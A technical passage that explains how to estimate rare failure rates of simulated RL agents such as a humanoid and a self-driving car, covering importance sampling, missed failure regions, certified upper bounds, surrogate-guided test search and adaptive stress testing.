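Uesato and colleagues also needed reference values to check the method's estimates against. They got these by plain sampling, with 5 million rollouts for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. At 2.5 seconds each, the humanoid rollouts would take one processor about 580 days. A tester using the method would not repeat these rollouts. But because the researchers needed them to confirm that the estimates were accurate, the evidence for the method comes from agents whose failure rates plain sampling could still measure.

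Simulation has become much faster since 2018. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) reports about 92,000 steps per second when training an agent on the same standing task with one graphics processor and a somewhat simplified physics model. At that speed, 110,000 full-length rollouts take about 20 minutes, less time than training the humanoid predictor took in 2018. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 730,000 steps per second on a consumer graphics processor. For a simulated humanoid that fails once in 110,000 rollouts, plain sampling may now be the simpler choice. Reducing the number of rollouts matters more when failures are much rarer, the simulation is slow, or the tests use real machines. Under plain sampling, 50 trials on a physical robot would yield only a handful of failures, as He and colleagues note.

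### Choosing among 50 checkpoints

A developer can also use failure estimates to choose which version of an agent to deploy. Uesato and colleagues took 50 checkpoints, or saved copies, of the humanoid agent at even intervals during training. They tried to pick the most reliable one with each estimator, giving every checkpoint the same number of rollouts. With plain sampling, 36 of the 50 checkpoints showed no failures, so there was no basis for choosing among them.

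The comparison used budgets of up to 500,000 rollouts, or 10,000 per checkpoint. An agent that falls once in 30,000 rollouts has a 72% chance of not falling in 10,000. In the workshop version of the paper, Uesato and colleagues report five repeats of the selection. In the median repeat, plain sampling picked a checkpoint that failed once in 30,000 rollouts, while the AVF estimator picked one that failed once in 100,000. The last checkpoint failed once in 50,000, so choosing by plain sampling was worse than keeping the final agent. All five AVF choices were more reliable than any of the plain-sampling choices.

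Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so the final agent was not the most reliable. The team attributes this to the small number of failures late in training, which gives the agent little to learn from. Average reward, the usual measure of progress, generally keeps rising and barely reflects such rare failures. Vardhan and Sztipanovits also saw uneven progress in their braking agents. They attribute large differences in how well the failure predictor worked to this unevenness, since earlier failures may be a poor guide to the final agent if training keeps changing how it behaves.

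Some of the unevenness on the humanoid may be chance. To measure the checkpoints' true failure rates, the team ran each one 160,000 times, for a total of 8 million rollouts and 231 processor-days. Even with that many rollouts, an agent that fails once in 50,000 would fall only about three times, so the exact ranking of the best checkpoints is uncertain. Two checkpoints never fell, and the team assigned them a rate of one in 160,000.

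### Running plain sampling alongside

As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest alternating AVF search with plain sampling. Each method gets half the rollouts, so a search takes at most about twice as many as the faster method would need alone. For the median humanoid, that is about 66 rollouts instead of 33. If the AVF were useless, it would be about 220,000 instead of 110,000.

For estimation, the loss of precision from splitting the budget between plain and AVF-guided rollouts depends on how the tester combines the two estimates. If a plain rollout has 34 times the variance of an AVF-guided one, an equal split and a simple average give 17.5 times the variance of using every rollout for the AVF estimator. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance reduces this factor to just under 2, but the tester has to estimate those variances from the same scarce failures.

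*Adaptive Monte Carlo via Bandit Allocation* (Neufeld, György and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that can improve on splitting the budget equally among estimators. The method treats each estimator like a slot machine with an unknown payout and decides after every draw which one to use next. Estimators whose results have a lower average square get more of the budget. All the estimators have the same true average, so a lower average square means a lower variance. As the number of draws grows, the error approaches that of the best single estimator.

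This works less well when failures are rare, because the early results can be misleading. If the AVF gives very low scores to some situations in which the agent fails, the AVF estimator will seldom test them. Its results will then look small and steady, so the allocation rule will tend to shift budget to it from plain sampling.

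## How the estimate goes wrong when the predictor misses a way of failing

When an estimator almost never tests some of the agent's failures, its estimates are low and vary little, so a tester can easily mistake them for precise ones. DeepMind's estimator is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average, but nearly all of them can be too low, and a tester normally runs only one evaluation. Other mistakes bias the estimator, and collecting more rollouts usually doesn't remove the bias.

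### Unbiased, but nearly always too low

Suppose a humanoid agent falls only from two kinds of pose. Region A contains poses that lean far backwards, and the agent falls from 10% of them. Region B contains twisted poses, and it falls from 5% of those. Each region has a natural share of 0.001, so the failure rate p is 0.0001 + 0.00005 = 0.00015.

The falls in region B are new, because earlier versions of the agent stayed upright there. A training log of 200,000 episodes would hold about 200 rollouts from B, all of them safe, so the failure predictor learns to score B as safe. It gives A the correct score of 0.1 and every other pose a score of 0.000001. The tester then runs 500 rollouts, sampled by the square-root rule.

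| | Region A | Region B | All other poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural share | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| True chance of a fall | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| Predicted chance of a fall | 10% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Share of tests | 24% | 0.076% | 76% |
| Importance weight | 0.0042 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Falls expected in 500 rollouts | 12 | 0.019 | 0 |

About 98% of evaluations include no fall from B and give an estimate near 0.0001, a third below the true rate of 0.00015. In the remaining 2%, a single fall from B adds 1.32/500, or 0.0026, to the estimate, which is more than 17 times the true rate. These rare, high estimates bring the average up to exactly the true rate.

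The measured error does not reveal this problem. When no fall from B occurs, the tester calculates a relative standard error of about 28%, but the true figure is about 240%. A standard 95% confidence interval misses the true failure rate in about 45% of evaluations instead of 5%.

Running more rollouts makes this worse at first. With 5,000 rollouts, the measured error shrinks to about 9%, but 83% of evaluations still include no fall from B, and nearly all the confidence intervals from those evaluations exclude the true rate. The tester needs about 26,000 rollouts to expect one fall from B, compared with 20,000 under plain sampling.

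### Errors that make the average wrong

If the predictor scored every pose outside A as exactly zero, the tester would never test B. This would violate the support condition, and the average estimate would be 0.0001.

A second kind of bias arises when testers divide by the sum of the test weights, instead of estimating the normaliser Z from separate draws as DeepMind's procedure does. Suppose the agent falls only from A and the proposal draws only from A. Dividing by the number of rollouts gives the correct rate, 0.0001. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 10%, the share of tests that end in a fall, because the weights are all equal. The proposal must also cover the safe poses to avoid this. The bias then shrinks as the sample grows, but it can be severe in small samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that with far too few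 samples there is an event to which this estimator almost certainly assigns a probability of exactly 1, even if the true probability is small.

Retraining the predictor on the test results also causes bias if the tester recalculates the old weights. Suppose an evaluation includes a fall from B, and the tester raises B's predicted chance of failure to 5%. The recalculated weight of that fall drops from 1.32 to about 0.007. The rare high estimates disappear, and the average estimate falls to about 0.0001, which is what it would be if B did not exist. The tester can avoid this by keeping the original weights for the old rollouts and using the new predictor only for new ones.

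Choosing the agent with the lowest estimate makes that agent look too reliable. Uesato and colleagues chose among 50 humanoid checkpoints this way. If all 50 were equally reliable and each evaluation produced 12 falls on average, the lowest count would be about 5, so the chosen checkpoint would look more than twice as reliable as it was. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem in their reported results by measuring the true failure rates separately. Other testers can avoid it by evaluating the chosen checkpoint again with new rollouts.

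A second evaluation doesn't help if the predictor misses a region. Suppose it covers region A but misses region B. One checkpoint fails on 10% of poses in A and none in B, while another fails on 5% in A and 10% in B. The second is less reliable, with a true failure rate of 0.00015 against 0.0001, but its estimate will usually be about 0.00005. Selecting checkpoints by their estimates therefore favours agents whose failures have moved into regions the predictor misses.

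Finally, the tester may have the wrong natural distribution. If backward-leaning poses are twice as common in use as in the tester's data, falls from A are also twice as common, but the estimate does not change. Plain sampling from the same data has the same error, and the tester cannot detect it from the test results.

### A theorem about confident underestimates

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that a proposal aimed at only one failure region can give a wrong estimate even when the measured error is small. In their example, X follows a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if X is at least γ or at most −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. The tester draws from a normal distribution centred on γ, so the proposal targets only the upper tail.

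The theorem applies when the sample size grows no faster than a fixed power of γ. As γ increases, the estimate approaches the probability of the upper tail alone. The true relative variance grows exponentially with γ, but the measured relative variance grows only in proportion to γ.

For example, let γ be 4 and k be 0.75, so that the system fails above 4 or below −3. The lower tail is about 43 times as likely as the upper one, but only about one in 800 billion draws from the proposal lands there. With 10,000 draws, the tester would report a failure probability of about 0.00003, with a measured error of 2%. The true probability is 0.00138, about 44 times as high.

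The same problem occurred when Arief and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method in an experiment with two failure regions. Their single-Gaussian proposal found only one region, and the estimates were consistently about 50% too low, even though the measured error was below 5% in most settings. A proposal made of two Gaussians worked well, but a tester would have to know that two were enough.

*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) shows that, for sums of independent random variables, an estimate made with a poor proposal and too few samples approaches the probability of a smaller event contained in the real one. The same thing happens in the humanoid example, where 0.0001 is the correct probability of falling from A, which is only part of the event of falling.

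Failure regions are easier to miss when failures are rarer. On a benchmark with three failure regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that a standard adaptive method tended to miss the third region as failures became rarer. A proposal with heavier tails, which draws distant situations more often, gave better estimates. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) found that the bias of two other adaptive methods grew with rarer failures and smaller samples. A bias measured over a limited number of repeats, such as the 100 in one of its tests, can combine real bias with sampling error, because even an unbiased estimator will look biased if none of the repeats produces one of the rare high estimates.

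### Checks that miss the problem

Standard checks on the weights would not reveal the missed region in the humanoid example. The effective sample size is about 380 out of 500, which looks adequate. For failed rollouts alone it is about 12, which is consistent with the measured error of 28% but gives no information about B.

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the measured variance is an unreliable test of whether an estimate has converged. They prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size by which an estimate will very probably have passed this test, however hard the problem is. The theorem matters more in principle than in practice, because for a tolerance of 0.1 that sample size is around 10^303. They also give a practical example in which the estimate is wrong although the measured error stays fairly small throughout a million draws.

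They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total, and give 1% as a possible threshold. In the humanoid example, that share is about 0.26%, so the estimate would pass. They also describe a case in which the check fails. The target distribution puts about half its probability on one point out of N, while the proposal draws all N points equally often. Until that point is drawn, all the weights are equal and the sample looks perfect.

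*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) also offers a check, based only on the observed weights, that is useful when a few extreme weights make an estimate unstable. But in the humanoid example, no weight exceeds 1.32, and the danger comes from many moderate weights on situations that the tester wrongly believes to be safe. Estimating the variance directly does not solve this either, since *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that doing so is usually harder than the original problem.

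### DeepMind's argument from low variance

Uesato and colleagues argue that their results show good coverage, meaning that the estimator samples all the ways the agent fails. They reason that if it vastly undersampled any of them, the large importance weights would make its variance become very large.

This is true of the actual variance. The DeepMind team could check it because they had reference failure rates from millions of plain rollouts, and a missed region would have shown up as a gap between the estimates and the reference rate. An ordinary tester has no reference rate and sees only the measured variance. In the humanoid example, the measured relative variance per rollout is usually about 41, while the true value is about 2,900.

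Even with reference rates, the team's factor-of-3 standard was too loose to rule out a missed region. With 600 rollouts, about 95% of the estimates in the humanoid example would meet it, although the estimator usually misses a third of the falls. The team also tried a factor of 2, but the estimator could miss up to about half of the falls and still meet that standard. The humanoid's reference rate was also uncertain by up to 20%.

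The team acknowledges that if the AVF scores some dangerous situations too low, the estimate will often be too low with limited samples. They argue that any targeted search is still a large improvement, because plain sampling would probably reveal no failures in a practical number of samples. This is a good argument for using the AVF to find failures, but a weaker one for trusting the failure rate it estimates. In the humanoid example, 500 plain rollouts include no fall 93% of the time, and the tester can then conclude only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. The AVF estimate is a third too low, even though it looks more precise than this loose but correct bound.

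### Trying to make the predictor safer

Uesato and colleagues point out that training on weaker agents usually makes the scores too high, and that the pseudocount raises the scores of unfamiliar poses. Neither effect helps in region B, because the weaker agents never fell there and the log contains about 200 safe rollouts from it. The predictor gives poses in B low scores because similar poses in the log did not lead to falls.

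A tester could also set a minimum score, which gives every situation some chance of being drawn and limits the size of the weights. But the minimum raises the scores of B and all the safe poses together, so B still gets no more tests than it would under plain sampling.

Lowering the exponent α has a similar effect because it brings the proposal closer to the natural distribution. The table shows the result for 500 rollouts in the humanoid example.

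| Exponent α | Falls expected from A | Chance of seeing a fall from B | Amount one fall from B adds, as a multiple of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 0.05 | 2.5% | 13 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 2.4% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 1.9% | 18 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.025% | 1,350 |

Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.25 barely increases the chance of finding B, but it removes most of the falls caused by A. Raising α to 1 reduces the measured error but makes B almost impossible to find. A tester who tunes α to reduce the measured error will therefore tend to choose a value that makes B hard to find.

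Defensive mixtures have the same limitation. Suppose the tester draws 90% of the tests from A and 10% from the natural distribution. An evaluation of 500 rollouts then contains 50 plain tests, and it is no more likely to include a fall from B than those 50 tests alone. Only one evaluation in 400 would include such a fall, which would have a weight of 10 and add more than 130 times the true rate to the estimate.

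A larger natural share helps only a little. In the original example, every pose outside A has the same score, so the proposal is already equivalent to a mixture with a natural share of 76%, yet it still misses B in 98% of evaluations. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses a mixture to cap the weights when testing language models, but a cap does not guarantee that a single estimate is close to the true rate.

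Running plain sampling alongside the AVF estimator has the same weakness. Uesato and colleagues suggest using the plain estimate if it is based on several failures or more, and the AVF estimate otherwise. In the humanoid example, plain sampling would take about 33,000 rollouts to find five falls, so with a smaller budget the tester would usually report the AVF estimate.

### When a missed region does little harm

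Missing a region matters only if it accounts for a substantial share of failures. In the two-tail theorem, the true variance still grows exponentially when k = 2. But with k = 2 and γ = 4, the missed tail contributes less than a billionth of the failure probability, so the estimate is almost exactly right.

In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that variance is too strict a standard for judging rare-event estimators. They estimated how often a neural network misreads a handwritten digit after random noise has altered the image. Finding 100 of the most likely ways for the noise to cause a misreading took a week of computing, and there were probably many more. Proposals aimed at one of them gave nearly the same estimates as proposals aimed at up to 41, and the estimates agreed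 with plain sampling wherever it was feasible.

Their results also show that this approach can underestimate the probability when the proposal misses a way of failing. In another experiment, they estimated the chance that a random walk moves a given distance from its starting point in either direction. Both directions were equally likely, but the proposal targeted only one. The estimate was 0.000318, with a margin of error of 0.000018, but the correct value was about twice as high. There was less than a 1% chance that even one of the 10,000 samples went far enough in the other direction.

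Bai and colleagues count this as a partial success because the estimate has the right order of magnitude, which may be enough for a rough risk assessment. But the method depends on targeting the most likely failures. Bai and colleagues could find these by optimisation because they knew the noise distribution and the network's structure. A failure predictor trained on old logs is not guaranteed to find them, and the region it misses may be the most important one.

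### Certifying an upper bound

Instead of a single estimate, a tester can report an upper bound that allows for failures not yet seen. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, calculate such a bound for a set of initial conditions that a simplified model says are safe. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Find:** Run tests near the suspected boundary between safe and failing conditions. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that also reports its own uncertainty, chooses most of the test points. The tester then draws a simple shape around the region that appears to fail.
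2. **Target:** Draw new tests from a defensive mixture of this region and the natural distribution.
3. **Certify:** Calculate an upper bound on the failure probability from the weighted results.

With N tests in the final step and a chance β of being wrong, the bound is

average weighted result + √(2V · ln(2/β)/N) + 7W · ln(2/β)/(3(N−1))

V is the measured variance of the weighted results, and W is the cap on the weights, equal to 1 divided by the natural share of the mixture. The last term allows for large weights that have not yet appeared, so the bound holds with the stated confidence even if the first step misses a failure region.

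This protection makes the upper bound loose. In the humanoid example, 500 rollouts with no fall from B give a 95% upper bound of about 2.3%, roughly 150 times the true rate. Nearly all of that 2.3% comes from the last term. Because W is always above 1, this method's 95% upper bound can never be below about 8.6/N, whereas plain sampling that finds no failures gives a bound of about 3/N.

No method can do much better without assuming something about where failures lie. Probabilities add up to 1 under both the natural distribution and the proposal, so a proposal that draws some situations more often must draw others less often. It therefore tests some region, with natural probability ε, no more often than plain sampling does. If the agent always failed in that region, n rollouts would miss all of those failures with probability at least (1−ε)^n. Ruling out such a failure region with 95% confidence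 takes about 3/ε rollouts, the same number plain sampling needs when it observes no failures.

The certified bound can still outperform plain sampling when failures are common enough for the last term to be small. Dietrich and colleagues tested two systems, both with failure rates around 1%. In the first, a car braking behind another, the rate was 0.00845. As the number of tests N grew, the gap between the bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for plain sampling.

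The second system was a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million tests each, the weighted method gave an upper bound of 0.0138 on the failure rate and plain sampling gave 0.0143. The true rate was about 0.0137, so the weighted method's bound was still above it even though the learned failure region missed some failures. The search in the method's first step takes runs beyond the million tests.

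The guarantee also requires the tester to know the natural probability of each initial condition, or at least the ratio of that probability to the one under the proposal. DeepMind's tester has to estimate the normaliser Z to get this ratio, so the bound would also have to allow for the error in that estimate. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, the assurance company where one of the paper's authors works, adds that the simulator must represent the real system well enough and the natural distribution must be appropriate. The bound does not account for errors in either the simulator or the distribution.

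### Assuming that worse conditions stay dangerous

Arief and colleagues make a stronger assumption, which lets their method, Deep-PrAE, certify low failure rates with far fewer runs. They assume that if a situation causes a failure, any situation at least as extreme in every respect also causes one. Under this assumption, which they call orthogonal monotonicity, one safe test shows that all situations milder in every respect are also safe.

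On a graph whose axes are two measures of severity, each safe test shows that every point in the rectangle between it and the origin is also safe. All failures therefore lie outside these rectangles, though some points there may be safe. The tester could estimate the probability of this outer region directly, but its jagged edge would require a very complicated proposal distribution.

Deep-PrAE therefore trains a neural network to separate safe from failing situations, then adjusts the network's threshold until everything the network labels safe lies inside the rectangles. Under the monotonicity assumption, the resulting classifier never labels a failing situation safe, though it may label a safe situation dangerous.

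In the second stage, an optimisation program finds the most likely situations in each part of the region labelled dangerous, and the tester builds a proposal around all of them. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of that region. This stage queries only the classifier, so it doesn't run the tested system again. The result is an upper bound on the failure probability, apart from a small sampling error. A similar method gives a lower bound.

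In the experiment with two failure regions, these bounds contained the true value in every setting, even though the first-stage samples came from the cross-entropy run that had found only one region. Arief and colleagues also tested a standard model of a self-driving car following a human driver whose acceleration varied randomly. They report that about 1,000 simulation runs, taking 400 seconds, were enough to assess whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, whereas plain sampling would have taken 3.7 months. They describe this task as only close to monotonic, so the formal guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

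Deep-PrAE assumes that an agent that is safe in an extreme situation is also safe in milder ones. This is less plausible for a learned agent that has practised some extreme situations more than moderate ones. DeepMind's driver trained on sharper turns than those in its tests, and it could handle a very sharp turn but crash on a gentler one. A safe run on the sharp turn would then lead Deep-PrAE to rule out the gentler one, and the second stage would not correct this because it never runs the agent.

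Deep-PrAE also assumes that the situation alone determines whether the system fails. In region B, the humanoid stays upright in 95% of rollouts, so a single safe rollout could lead the method to label dangerous poses safe.

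## Software testers that search with a classifier trained on training-time failures

Software engineers have adapted DeepMind's idea to find many different failures for developers to fix, without estimating how often they occur. Biagiola and Tonella built a tool called Indago that trains a classifier on the initial conditions that the agent passed or failed during training. The classifier is a surrogate, a model that takes little compute and is used in place of running the agent. DeepMind's search picks the highest-scoring of many randomly drawn initial conditions, whereas Indago modifies an initial condition step by step to raise its score.

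### How Indago searches

Biagiola and Tonella tested agents on three simulated tasks:

- **Parking:** a car must reach a target space without hitting parked cars. The initial condition sets the target, the car's position and heading, and which of 20 spaces are occupied.
- **Humanoid:** a body must walk for 300 steps without falling. The initial condition is 47 joint positions and velocities.
- **Driving:** a car must follow a track using camera images. Twelve commands set the track's shape.

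Each agent had succeeded in all of its last 100 training episodes. The logs held only 194 to 270 failures per task, excluding the first 30% of episodes. The classifier is a small neural network, much like DeepMind's driving predictor, but it receives no description of the agent's stage of training, so it cannot learn that some failures become less likely as training goes on. Discarding early episodes is a cruder way to account for this.

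The team chose classifiers mainly for precision (the share of predicted failures that are real) and accepted low recall (the share of real failures that the classifier predicts). Precision and recall were 24% and 17% for parking, 62% and 48% for the humanoid, and 25% and 12% for driving. These figures probably understate how well the classifiers predict the finished agent's failures, because the test data included failures from early in training, when the agents failed almost everywhere.

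The search then runs as follows:

1. Start from a random initial condition or from a seed, one in which the agent failed during training.
2. Change a value, either at random or by choosing the one that most affects the classifier's score.
3. Keep the change if the result is valid and scores higher, and repeat until time runs out.
4. Run the agent from the final version.

This is hill climbing. Indago can also use a genetic algorithm, which evolves a whole population of initial conditions and swaps parts between them.

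### Comparison with DeepMind's sampling

Biagiola and Tonella compared Indago with random testing and with DeepMind's sampling, which used the same classifier and search time per test as Indago. They generated 100 initial conditions with each method and repeated this ten times. The table gives the average number of failures for the Indago versions that used seeds and changed the most influential values.

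| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepMind's sampling | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Sampling matched hill climbing on parking, where random layouts are quick to generate and most of their values are discrete. It did worse on the humanoid, where random draws seldom hit a high-scoring combination of 47 continuous values. It also did worse on driving, where strict rules make valid tracks slow to generate.

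Some of Indago's advantage may come from finding old failures again, since a search that starts from a logged failure can return it unchanged. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 tests per method and counted only failures that were not in the log. On driving, with a single classifier of Indago's type, the genetic algorithm found 0.4 new failures, while ranking 3,000 random candidates (essentially DeepMind's method) found 4.2. On the humanoid, ranking found 11.6, hill climbing 10.8 and the genetic algorithm 9.4. Indago's searches were clearly ahead only on parking, with about 5 new failures against 2. These counts may include near-copies of logged failures, because a failure counted as new if it differed only in the fourth decimal place.

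The failures appear to be real weaknesses in the agents. When Biagiola and Tonella resumed training the agents on the initial conditions where they had failed, the agents learned to handle those conditions, so the tasks were not impossible.

### Measuring the diversity of failures

A hundred failures with one cause may teach a developer no more than a single failure. Biagiola and Tonella therefore grouped the failures from all methods into clusters, once by initial condition and once by the path the agent took. Coverage is the share of clusters in which a method found at least one failure. Entropy measures how evenly its failures are spread:

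entropy = −Σ ηᵢ log₂ ηᵢ / log₂ k

Here k is the number of clusters and ηᵢ is the share of the method's failures in cluster i. Entropy is 0 when all failures fall in one cluster and 1 when they are spread evenly.

On the driving task, the genetic algorithm's 42 failures had an entropy of 98% by track shape but only 13% by the car's path, so many different tracks had led to much the same crash. Hill climbing found only 11 failures, but their entropy by path was 87%, so a developer can probably learn more from them.

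These measures can be coarse. On parking, DeepMind's sampling had an input coverage of 50% and an entropy of zero, so all its failures fell in the same cluster, out of two. With only two clusters, a single failure gives 50% coverage, and random testing reached 55% with about one failure per run.

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) presents Indago-Nexus, a tool that searches for initial conditions that both score high and differ from those it has already selected. On parking, it found a median of 10 failures, against 14.5 for Indago's genetic algorithm, but its failures covered 7 clusters instead of 5. On driving, they covered 5.5 clusters instead of 3, although the result varied widely between runs. On the humanoid, both tools typically covered one cluster.

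### Why the result is not a failure rate

The driver crashed on 42% of the genetic algorithm's tracks, but this percentage measures the search's success at finding crashes rather than the driver's reliability. Weighting the crashes would require each track's natural probability and its probability under the search, neither of which is available.

The chance that the search produces a particular track depends on the seeds, the classifier and a long series of random changes, and there is no practical formula for it. The search also moves towards high scores, so it may have no chance of ending on some tracks where the agent crashes, which would violate the support condition.

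The natural probability is missing because the simulator's track generator does not imitate real roads. Every track must have at least three curves, including one of at least 120 degrees. Even within the simulator, the failure rate depends heavily on the source of the tracks. When Xu and colleagues reran the finished driver on logged tracks, it failed on 12.8% of them, but it failed in under 2% of random tests on newly generated tracks, a gap they do not explain.

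On the humanoid and driving tasks, Indago counts an initial condition as a failure only if the agent fails in more than half of ten runs. A pose from which the agent falls four times in ten therefore counts as safe, although it adds to the failure rate.

A tester could still use Indago's failures to decide where to concentrate a proposal distribution, then run separate weighted tests. The classifier could also replace the failure predictor in DeepMind's estimator, but its scores would need correcting first. Indago weights the training examples so that failures and successes have equal total influence. If 2% of the examples are failures, this multiplies the predicted odds of failure by 49. A true chance of 1% becomes a score of about 33%, and a true chance of 50% becomes 98%. With uncorrected scores, the square-root rule would test the second situation only 1.7 times as often as the first,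 instead of seven times, so the estimate would need more rollouts.

### Would a Bayesian network do better?

In *Surrogate Reloaded*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, Montero González (2025) replaced Indago's classifier with a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number. This should reduce overfitting when failures are scarce. On parking, the only task tested, the genetic algorithm found 19.1 failures in 50 tests with the Bayesian network and 15.0 with the original classifier. Coverage, measured by the car's path, rose from 43% to 76%.

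The Bayesian network had higher precision than the original model (19% against 11%) but lower recall (31% against 48%). The thesis reports 0.191 for both precision and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. That does not fit a recall of 31%, so the true precision may be nearer 14%. The two models ranked failures above successes almost equally well.

It is doubtful that the gain came from the Bayesian design. Montero González tried 144 versions of the new network but did not retune the original. Of the ten versions used to guide the search, eight found fewer failures than the original classifier. The best one kept its lead in 50 new runs, so its result was not due to chance. But careful tuning might have improved the original as much.

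Scores on held-out data also poorly predicted which version would find the most failures. The version that ranked failures best on the test set found only 13. In *Surrogate Reloaded*, a companion project that used convolutional networks, Braszczyński also found that high validation scores did not identify the best surrogate for the search.

### Adapting the surrogate to the agent under test

A tester without training logs can start with a surrogate of a different agent and correct it during testing. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two team games and a two-legged walker. The method draws a share ε of tests from the natural distribution. For each remaining test, it keeps drawing until the surrogate's score exceeds a threshold.

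This is a defensive mixture, so its importance weights are known, unlike those of Indago's search. Yang and colleagues use the weights to correct the surrogate's training but do not report a failure rate.

When many tests can be run, the method retrains the surrogate after every 5,000 tests. The table shows the change over 150,000 tests with ε = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5.

| | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
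|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredatorPrey (catching prey) | 6% | 25% | 56% | 24% |
| CoopNavi (reaching landmarks) | 14% | 64% | 37% | 51% |
| BipedalWalker (crossing rough ground) | 17% | 35% | 41% | 27% |

Precision rose in all three tasks, so a larger share of the targeted tests ended in failure. Recall fell in two of them, and with no natural tests it dropped to 10% in PredatorPrey and 4% in BipedalWalker. The surrogate then learned only from situations it already predicted to be dangerous, so the tests could not correct its mistakes about situations it predicted to be safe.

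Low recall matters little for finding failures, but it would make an estimate of the failure rate unreliable. With ε = 0.2, a failure that scores below the threshold has an importance weight of 5. If failures are rare and the test data reflect natural frequencies, a surrogate with recall R gives roughly (1−R)/0.2 times the variance of plain sampling. For PredatorPrey, this factor is about 2.2 before retraining and 3.8 after it, so the improved surrogate would give a higher-variance estimate. Recall would have to exceed about 80% before the method needed fewer rollouts than plain sampling.

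When tests are scarce, Yang and colleagues combine three existing surrogates and adjust only their weights. They measure performance by average precision, which is 1 when every failure ranks above every success and equals the failure rate when the ranking is random. After 10,000 tests in CoopNavi, the combination had an average precision of 0.54, compared with 0.21 for a single retrained surrogate. However, one of the three surrogates had been trained on the agent under test, and a tester facing an unfamiliar agent would not have such a surrogate. The combination scored 0.47 before any adjustment, so most of its advantage came from that surrogate.

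### How well training failures predict the final agent's failures

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, with reruns that covered the parking and driving agents as well as the humanoid. The percentages below are approximate and calculated from their counts.

| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged failures that the finished agent still fails | 40% | 41% | 62% |
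| Logged successes that it now fails | 0.5% | 4% | 6% |
| Share of its failures that the log records as successes | 30% | 57% | 44% |

Logged failures strongly predict where the finished agent will fail. On parking, the agent was about 90 times as likely to fail from the initial conditions of a logged failure as from those of a logged success, and on the other tasks about ten times as likely. But many of its failures came from initial conditions that earlier versions had handled. Some of these changes from success to failure are probably due to chance, since Xu and colleagues relied on single runs and an agent can fail on one run and succeed on the next.

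A classifier of Indago's type extracted only part of this information. Its average precision on the rerun outcomes was 0.06 for parking, 0.15 for the humanoid and 0.24 for driving, roughly two to four times that of a random ranking. Xu and colleagues' surrogate reached 0.12, 0.20 and 0.42. The surrogate learns from every logged step how a rollout unfolds, then predicts failure by simulating whole rollouts inside the learned model. Training it takes 20 minutes to an hour, compared with less than 10 minutes for the classifier.

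Near misses can help train a predictor when the log contains few failures. Biagiola and Tonella trained a second set of agents on easier tasks, which left only 17 logged failures for parking and 13 for driving. They trained a surrogate to predict how close each rollout came to failing. For the humanoid, they measured closeness by how near the torso came to the height that counts as a fall. Searching with this surrogate found 12 humanoid failures in 100 tests, against 3 with the pass-or-fail classifier. On driving the figures were 10 and 3, and on parking both found 3. The humanoid result suggests that a graded height score might have helped in DeepMind's test too. But the benefit may depend on the log, because in Xu and colleagues' data a similar surrogate ranked humanoid failures slightly worse than the classifier did.

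Neither kind of surrogate is reliable where the log has no examples. For target parking spaces missing from the training data, the classifier scored a failing layout above a safe one only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The surrogate that simulates whole rollouts did so 63% of the time.

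## Adaptive stress testing of aircraft collision avoidance

DeepMind's method and Indago both choose each episode's starting situation. Some failures depend more on disturbances during the episode, such as another pilot's sudden turn. Adaptive stress testing uses an adversary that chooses these disturbances to make the system fail. The adversary receives a higher reward for disturbances that are naturally likely, so the search should end on a plausible failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to software that keeps aircraft from colliding.

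### Rewarding likely failures

At each step t of an episode, the simulator is in some state sₜ and normally draws a disturbance xₜ with probability P(xₜ | sₜ). The adversary replaces this random draw with its own choice. Its task is to

maximise P(x₀ | s₀) · P(x₁ | s₁) · … · P(x_T | s_T), provided that the episode ends in failure

This is the most-likely-failure task in the survey by Corso and colleagues. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so Lee and colleagues turn the product into a sum by taking logarithms. The adversary receives:

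- log P(xₜ | sₜ) at each step before the end;
- a fixed bonus of zero or more if the episode ends in failure;
- −d if it ends safely, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the system came to failing.

Suppose that at each step another aircraft holds its course with probability 0.9, turns gently towards the tested aircraft with probability 0.09, or turns sharply towards it with probability 0.01. The table compares three paths of three steps each.

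| Other aircraft's choices | Outcome | Product of probabilities | Sum of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, hold, hold | Safe | 0.729 | −0.32 |
| Gentle, gentle, gentle | Failure | 0.00073 | −7.22 |
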